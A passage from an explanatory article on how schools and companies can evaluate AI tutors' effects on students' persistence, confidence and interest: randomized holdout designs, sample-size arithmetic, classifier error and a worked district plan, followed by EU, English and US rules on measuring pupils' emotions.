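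The outside partners help, but they are not independent auditors, because Tartu and Stanford helped create the suite they are now testing and OpenAI is part of the research team. OpenAI has also started a research network called the Learning Lab, whose findings are meant to inform the company's products as well as the field, according to SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*. A more detached review came from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which AI Leap commissioned to assess the programme's risks. One of the 12 risks it identified is that an app controlled by an outside company could carry values that conflict with Estonia's. The centre advised judging the app by the goals of Estonian education, and this advice applies equally to the graders, because someone has to decide what counts as "productive" engagement.

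OpenAI also wants to use the suite to improve its models, which would gradually make the graders' scores worse evidence about students. The company could answer much of the criticism by publishing the graders' error rates, keeping some outcomes out of training and letting its partners publish whatever they find. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* reported at the launch that there were no long-term results yet.

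### What each method can detect

**Short questions at random moments** suit emotions, which pass too quickly for a questionnaire at the end of term. A practice website might ask Ines once or twice a week how she feels about the problem in front of her, so she doesn't have to remember months later. However, a student who is fed up may close the laptop before the question appears, so the answers can miss the worst moments. Frequent questions can also irritate students and change the mood they are supposed to record. A school can check for this by asking a few randomly chosen students much less often and comparing the two groups at the end. The answers should also change with events, for instance by getting worse after three errors in a row.

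Asking students for their **chance of success before each unaided problem** measures calibration, or how well their confidence matches their results. Some students will type 50 every time or aim low to be safe. One check is to let students choose which two problems count towards a small prize. Students who mean their estimates should mostly choose the problems they rated highest. Luck makes a single student's over- or underconfidence too uncertain to put in a school report, but averages across many classes are much steadier.

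**Behaviour logs** record skips, attempts and time for every user at almost no cost, but they are easy to misread. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a short lesson in Esperanto. Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions, which looks like less effort, but they scored no differently on the unaided exam than students without it. To find out what a skip or a long pause means on a particular website, researchers can sit with a small random sample of students and note what each one was doing at the time.

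**Transcript classifiers** can process more chats than any team of people could read, but small error rates matter when the behavior being measured is rare. Suppose students give up in 50 of 1,000 chats. A classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 40 real cases and about 48 false ones. Suppose an update to the tutor then leads students to write shorter replies, and the false-alarm rate rises to 8%. The total flagged rises from 88 to 116, so students seem to be giving up in about a third more chats, although the true number is still 50.

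To check a classifier's accuracy, researchers should have people label a random sample of chats without seeing the classifier's labels, and repeat this for each language, age group and version of the tutor. They should also check whether students whose chats are flagged often skip more problems in a supervised lesson. This was impossible in Sierra Leone because researchers couldn't link chats to individual students. Labels such as "frustrated" are even less reliable because they are guesses about feelings, and the law limits some such guesses.

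**Periods without AI**, scheduled at random, show what students do on their own. If a class loses its tutor in two random weeks of the term, comparing those weeks with the others shows how much students rely on it at that point. The comparison can't show what months of use have done to them, because they carry any lasting effects into the weeks without it. To measure those effects, researchers need to compare them with students who never had the tutor, testing both groups in the same supervised week without AI. It is best to announce the week in advance, so that surprise and annoyance aren't mistaken for low persistence, and to check that phones are away.

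### Why logs need a holdout group

Logs alone can't show what a tutor causes, because students decide how much to use it. Suppose 1,000 students have a tutor that makes no difference at all to persistence. Of these, 400 find algebra hard and, when working alone, attempt 60% of the problems within their reach. The other 600 find it easier and attempt 85%. The students who find it hard use the tutor more, so the heavy users are 300 of the 400 but only 150 of the 600. Average persistence is then:

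- **Heavy users:** (300 × 0.60 + 150 × 0.85) ÷ 450 = 0.68
- **Light users:** (100 × 0.60 + 450 × 0.85) ÷ 550 = 0.80

Heavy users of a tutor can persist much less than other students even if the tutor had no effect. A larger sample would only make the misleading estimate more precise. Research in Estonia's *ai may hinder students performance* (2025) reports that among 231 students, those who used chatbots more often had lower results, perhaps because struggling students turned to AI more often.

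A holdout group solves the problem. If the school picks 500 of the students at random to go without the tutor, about 40% of each group will find algebra hard, and both groups will average about 0.75. Any difference beyond chance must come from the offer of the tutor. The comparison has to include everyone in both groups, even students who were offered the tutor and never opened it.

Schools and companies can measure a tutor's effects by randomly assigning students to different kinds of help within a product that is already in use. In the UK trial of Google's LearnLM, researchers randomly gave each student either written hints or a live tutoring session within the mathematics platform their school already used. *The Effects of AI Feedback*, a trial registered in Peru, uses the same approach for one week on a platform for primary pupils. In one group, pupils see only "correct" or "incorrect",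 while the other group gets AI-generated feedback.

Randomizing individual students works well for a small change that classmates will hardly notice. When a tutor changes the whole lesson, researchers usually randomize classes or schools instead. *The Personalization Trap* assigns about 100 schools in Lima to test whether AI tutoring helps students become better learners or makes them dependent on it. *Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity* staggers the introduction of a classroom tool across Czech and Slovak schools, so schools that start later serve as the comparison group until they get it. Its main outcome is curiosity, and it also measures mental health to check for harm. Staggering is easier to defend to parents because every school eventually gets the tool, but once they all have it, no comparison group remains.

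Students in a holdout group today can still use other AI tools. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, says in ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* that students already have a device in their pocket that answers everything. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding this tutor to whatever students would have used anyway. A district deciding whether to buy the tutor needs that figure, but a difference of zero wouldn't show that AI in general is harmless.

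### How many students does it take?

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

**students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²**

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in SD. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD requires 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 students per group.

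Assigning whole classes takes more students, as the Maryland trial with its 30 instructors showed. The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variation that lies between classes. If it is 0.05 and classes have 25 students, the required number grows by a factor of:

**1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2**

Each group then needs about 3,450 students, or 138 classes. A district with only ten classes in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 SD or larger. It would do better to run a joint trial with neighbouring districts, because finding no harm in its own trial would not rule out a smaller harmful effect.

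Even a large project can leave wide uncertainty about the size of an effect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared how much results had changed from earlier years in classes with and without instructor-designed AI, mostly using supervised paper exams. The estimated gain was 0.32 SD, with a 95% range from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be very small or large.

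A study needs more students when few of them use the tutor. In Estonia, 29% of invited students used the app in a month. If it changed persistence by 0.10 SD among users and not at all among the rest, the average change would be 0.029 SD. Detecting that would take about 18,700 students per group, almost as many as the whole programme invited. Measuring persistence before the tutor is introduced reduces the number needed. If students' persistence in September has a correlation of 0.6 with their persistence in December, adjusting for the September measurement cuts the sample needed to detect an average change of 0.10 SD from 1,570 students per group to about 1,000.

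### Missing students, many outcomes and new versions

Students who stop using a tutor can stay in the study if researchers measure them outside the tutor. Students who miss the measurement are a bigger problem. In one ChatGPT trial that Contractor and Reyes summarise, 15 of 125 medical students (12%) withdrew. This might not bias the results if they left for reasons unrelated to the tutor, but a tutor that makes some students hate mathematics may also make them skip the survey about it.

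Suppose 20% of the tutor group and 10% of the holdout group are missing, and persistence among everyone else averages 0.78 in both. If the missing students would have averaged 0.50, the true averages are 0.72 and 0.75, so the tutor has lowered persistence slightly even though the available data show no difference. Measuring during an ordinary compulsory lesson prevents much of this missing data. Researchers can also follow up with a random sample of the missing students, and they should report how low the missing scores would have to be to change the conclusion.

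Tracking many outcomes makes chance findings likely. On a dashboard with five independent outcomes for each of four groups of students, a tutor with no effect has a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Checking repeatedly also increases the risk. If the tutor has no effect, someone who checks one outcome ten times during a term and stops at the first significant result will find a false effect about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

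A study's conclusion can depend on which outcome is chosen, even when every result is real. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 students in which access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of their work, but the gain in originality came from training in causal reasoning. A company that chose its outcome after seeing the results could report whichever looked best. Researchers should therefore name two or three main outcomes before they see any data. Splitting the 5% significance threshold equally among three outcomes raises the number of students needed per group from 1,570 to about 2,100.

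The tutor may also change during a study. AI Leap adjusts its app whenever it falls short of the 19 criteria, and plans to make it more flexible in the programme's second year. Comparing students with a holdout group remains valid after an update, but the result becomes an average over several versions of the tutor, some of which no longer exist. The district can ask the company to freeze one version for a term. If an update can't wait, giving it to a random half of the users first lets researchers measure its effect. The graders are often language models too, so they can also change. When one does, researchers should run the new grader on old chats before comparing results from different months.

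### What should trigger a change?

Companies and schools find it easiest to react to satisfaction figures because these arrive first. Doing so would be risky in Estonia, where students complain most about the questions that are meant to make them think. If the programme responds by giving more direct answers before the persistence results arrive, it may remove the feature it set out to test.

A better trigger is a non-inferiority test against the specification's margins. The tutor stays if it passes and has to change if its whole 95% range lies beyond a limit. If the range crosses a limit, the next step is to collect more data and perhaps talk with teachers. Small early warnings, such as a jump in messages like "just tell me", should lead someone to read fifty chats that week rather than switch anything off.

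A programme can also use evaluation to decide who gets a tutor next. Laura Kalda, AI Leap's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme is waiting for an impact study before approaching primary pupils, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

### A one-term plan for a school district

A district might have 320 ninth-grade algebra classes, each with 25 students and its own teacher, and want to know whether to keep a guarded tutor. It randomly assigns classes within each school so that, across the district, 160 get the tutor and 160 keep their usual practice software until next term. Each group then has 4,000 students, and the district can lose 13% of each group and still have about 3,480 in it.

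Before the draw, a university team with no ties to the company publishes the planned outcomes and limits. The company doesn't change the tutor during the term and never sees the test problems. The main measure is a supervised session on paper. Students get eight problems that at least half of similar students can solve. Before each problem, they estimate their chance of solving it, and they may skip any of them. They also answer four questions about their interest in mathematics and their self-efficacy without AI.

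| Week | Tutor classes | Holdout classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised session | Supervised session |
| 2–12 | Tutor in two lessons a week, with logs and chat records | Usual software in the same two lessons, with logs |
| 2–12 | One question at a random moment each week | The same question |
| 4, 8 and 12 | Two people each label 200 random chats to check the classifier | – |
| 7 | Supervised session | Supervised session |
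| 13 | Tutor off, supervised session and algebra test | Software off, supervised session and algebra test |
| 14 | Tutor still off, second supervised session | Software still off, second supervised session |

Teachers can take a student off the tutor at any time, and the student's data stay in the analysis. In week 7, the team checks only persistence, and pauses the tutor only if the entire 99% interval for the difference in persistence lies beyond the limit. This strict rule offsets the added chance of a false alarm from checking the data an extra time.

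The week 13 results below are invented. The ranges assume an intraclass correlation of 0.05 and a spread among students of 0.30 for persistence and 0.25 for bias.

| Measure without AI | Limit | Result, with 95% range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra test | Must be a gain | +0.11 SD (0.04 to 0.18) | Met |
| Persistence, all students | Fall of less than 0.05 | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.00) | Met |
| Persistence, quarter with lowest initial self-efficacy | Fall of less than 0.05 | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) | Unclear |
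| Interest in mathematics | Fall of less than 0.10 SD | −0.01 SD (−0.08 to 0.06) | Met |
| Calibration bias | −0.05 to +0.10, or closer to zero than in the holdout classes | +0.13 (0.12 to 0.14), against +0.08 in the holdout classes | Broken |

The students have learned more algebra, but they overestimate what they can do alone by more than the district allows. The district can keep the tutor, but it asks the company to end each topic with two problems without hints. Students state their chance of solving each problem and then see how they did. Next term all 320 classes get the tutor, as the district promised, and the district holds a second draw to choose the 160 that get the new version.

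In week 14, after two weeks without the tutor, the persistence of students with low initial self-efficacy is only 0.01 below that of similar students in the holdout classes, with a range from −0.04 to +0.02. The earlier drop in their persistence was probably temporary, so they keep the tutor. Their teachers get a list of the classes where the drop was largest, and the team puts this group at the top of next term's plan.

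## What do law and ethics allow schools and companies to measure?

Schools in the European Union may ask students whether algebra bores them, but may not use a webcam to infer boredom from their faces. In England, the government expects classroom chatbots to check what students type for signs of distress. US federal law has no general ban on AI that infers students' emotions, though older laws on school records and surveys limit what schools can collect.

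### The EU ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's online summary of the law, *AI Act*. It applies to companies that sell such systems for this purpose and to schools that use them.

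The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data drawn from a person's body or movements. This includes faces, voices, posture, heartbeats and the way someone types, but not written text. The article doesn't mention biometric data; the Commission takes that limit from the Act's definition of emotion recognition.

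These guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges. The court could read the ban more widely, since the article's wording would also cover text, or more narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if they can identify a person uniquely. Under that definition, the ban might not cover a webcam system that couldn't tell Ines from her classmates.

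The table applies the Commission's reading to four ways of measuring feelings in a school.

| Method | Allowed? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam that detects boredom | No | Tracking students' gaze only to catch cheating, without inferring emotions |
| Voice analysis that detects frustration | No | Analysing only a transcript of the words (probably allowed) |
| Classifier that reads frustration in typed messages | Yes | Adding typing rhythm as a clue |
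| Questionnaire about feelings | Yes | Using AI to read students' faces while they answer |

The guidelines don't discuss questionnaires, but a student who reports her own feelings provides no biometric data, and adding up her answers doesn't require AI. Data protection law still applies to her answers and messages.

The Act doesn't list boredom among its examples of emotions, but the European Commission says the list is incomplete and specifically rules out inferring students' interest and attention. Tiredness counts as a physical state rather than an emotion, so webcam software could lawfully detect that Ines is sleepy but not that she is bored, even though her face may look much the same in both cases.

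Reporting only a class average probably wouldn't make the webcam lawful, because a program that reads 25 faces still infers each student's emotions before averaging the results. A microphone that measures general noise is different because it doesn't infer anyone's emotions.

The Commission reads the two exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health. Emotion recognition may help a student with autism, but a school can't use it to monitor students' motivation, well-being or satisfaction with their learning. The article has no exception for consent, so a parent's consent wouldn't make a boredom detector lawful. The Act exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, which may permit a laboratory experiment but not an ordinary classroom product.

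Whether the ban applies also depends on who chose the tool. It covers a language app that tries to detect nervousness in Ines's voice if her school requires her to use it, but not if she downloads it on her own.

### High-risk uses and their dates

The Act allows high-risk AI but attaches duties such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text, which lists four uses in education:

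- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can get access to
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban, such as the language app at home, is also high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the item on learning outcomes to evaluations that count towards a final grade or a similar decision, although the item itself seems to cover any tutor that uses a student's answers to choose her next problem. Tutors that give feedback and dashboards that track engagement would generally not be high-risk. A dashboard that shows Ines's teacher how often she skips problems would therefore not be subject to these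 duties, but it probably would be if the school bought it to decide who may take advanced mathematics.

The duties for these uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The ban on inferring emotions already applies.

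### England's product standards

The UK Department for Education has published more detailed expectations for classroom chatbots in *Generative AI*, its product safety standards for England, updated on 19 January 2026. The standards are not law, but meeting them can help companies and schools comply with data protection and online safety laws. Davies (2026) notes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the updates reflect what students asked for in a consultation.

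The clauses on cognitive development describe something close to a guarded tutor. A product should begin with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often pupils have it do their thinking for them. Switching to a mode that gives answers more freely should take some effort or need a teacher's approval, so a simple toggle like the one for OpenAI's study mode would probably not be enough.

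The department also expects companies to publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review intervals. This comes close to asking them to measure affective side effects, but they can choose the outcomes and could leave out persistence or liking for a subject.

To protect pupils' emotional and social development, products should not imply that they have feelings or try to build a personal relationship with a pupil. They should avoid even "I think" outside role play. They should also set time limits and avoid prolonging sessions. The clauses on manipulation rule out motivating pupils through flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt, fear or pressure to keep up with classmates. A tutor could presumably still tell Ines when she has expanded the brackets correctly.

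Products should also look for distress in pupils' language and behaviour, and raise serious concerns with the school's safeguarding lead. The Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* cites the risk of a link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm.

Yet the Department for Education also says that a product's prompts should not elicit "personal or affective disclosures". A chatbot may therefore detect that Ines is upset but shouldn't start a conversation about how she feels. Asking her how likely she thinks she is to solve an equation seems acceptable because the question is about the task. A weekly question about her mood would be safer on a teacher's or researcher's questionnaire than in the chatbot.

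### US rules on pupils' data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers online services that collect personal information from children under 13, so it protects Ines's younger brother but not Ines. A company generally needs a parent's consent to collect this information, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has let schools consent for parents if the company uses the data only for education. A company may not make a child provide more information than an activity reasonably requires.

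Amendments adopted in 2025 added voiceprints and facial templates to the definition of personal information and forbade companies to keep children's data indefinitely. A tutor may record a child's spoken question without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer the question and deletes it immediately afterwards. This exception wouldn't cover analysing the recording for mood, because that would be a different use.

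The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act covers the records that federally funded schools, and companies acting for them, keep about identifiable students. Schools usually need a parent's consent to disclose these records, with exceptions for contractors under the school's control and for some studies meant to improve teaching. Parents may inspect the records, so if the school kept a weekly frustration score for Ines, her parents could probably ask to see it. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college.

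The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment covers surveys on sensitive subjects, including a pupil's "mental or psychological problems". If the federal Department of Education funds the survey, a school needs a parent's written consent before requiring a pupil to take part. For other surveys on these subjects, schools generally have to notify parents and let them opt out.

Asking Ines how confident she is about algebra probably wouldn't trigger these rules, but a questionnaire about severe anxiety might. The law also mentions an "analysis, or evaluation", which could arguably include a program that looks for depression in pupils' messages. Federal law can therefore set stricter requirements for giving a fifteen-year-old a questionnaire than for using a webcam to observe them, which is roughly the reverse of the EU's approach. States add their own rules, some of which are stricter.

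### Should anyone monitor children's feelings?

Ines's school may choose the tutor and require her to use it. People who favour monitoring argue that if this exposes her to harm that may not show in her marks, the school has a duty to check for it. Waiting for complaints isn't enough, because a discouraged student may go quiet or blame herself.

Opponents reply that monitoring can itself do harm. If Ines knows that software scores her messages for frustration and sends the scores to her teacher, she can no longer make mistakes in private. She may also start hiding her frustration, which would make the scores unreliable.

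AI Laws' *Teaching without emotions* argues that using people's emotions to govern them strengthens those who already have power over them, through surveillance that is hard to see or contest, even if the system is accurate. Accuracy could make this worse, because a company that knows exactly when a student is about to get bored can use that information to teach her better or just to keep her online.

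Teachers also read and influence their pupils' feelings, and few parents object. But Ines can see her teacher doing it and can answer back, and the teacher earns nothing extra if Ines stays an hour longer. A reasonable test for an AI tutor is whether Ines would still accept its influence if she knew what it was doing. Showing her that she solved five equations alone would pass this test, but giving her an easy problem just before asking how confident she feels would fail it.

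Being clear about the purpose of the measurement resolves much of this dispute. To find out whether a tutor makes students more anxious, a school needs average anxiety levels for students with and without it. It doesn't need to know how a particular student felt on a particular evening, which is the kind of detail most of the objections are about.

Schools and companies can't help a child in danger if they see only averages, so serious distress is a harder case. A narrow search for signs of danger seems justified if a trained person reads the alerts. But the English standards count surges in night-time use as a sign of distress, and many of those surges will come from pupils with homework due the next day. The standards also ask for reports on every learner's level of personal and emotional engagement, which is a lot of monitoring for pupils who are only bored or annoyed, even though the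 reports leave out the content of messages.

### Possible compromises

Reporting only group results protects individuals, but results for small groups can still reveal one person's answer. Suppose a dashboard shows an average interest in mathematics of 3.20 for a class of 25. Ines moves to another class, nobody else changes their answer, and the average for the remaining 24 becomes 3.25. The total has fallen from 80 to 78, so Ines's rating was 2. Publishing results once a term for a whole school, with no separate figures for small groups, makes it much harder to work out a student's answer.

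Researchers should get the child's own agreement, called assent, as well as consent from parents. Neither means much if refusing leaves a student without a lesson, so students should be able to use the tutor without taking part in the research. Researchers should also tell students in plain words what they record and who sees it. If many students refuse, the averages become less reliable, but researchers should accept this to give students a real choice.

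Keeping chats only briefly limits the damage from a leak and the temptation to find new uses for the data. A company could delete chats 30 days after labelling them, while a university keeps the scores under code numbers until the last follow-up. Deleting the chats makes it harder to test new classifiers on old data, but keeping a small sample from students who have agreed to it would mostly solve that problem.

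An outside auditor could check that the company deletes the data and doesn't use them for advertising or grading. The auditor could also test whether the classifier makes more mistakes with some pupils, such as those writing in a second language. The Department for Education already expects companies to get permission before using pupils' work for product improvement or model training. For under-18s, that permission has to come from a parent or guardian. A company that measures children's feelings to judge its tutor would have to ask again before training the tutor on their chats.
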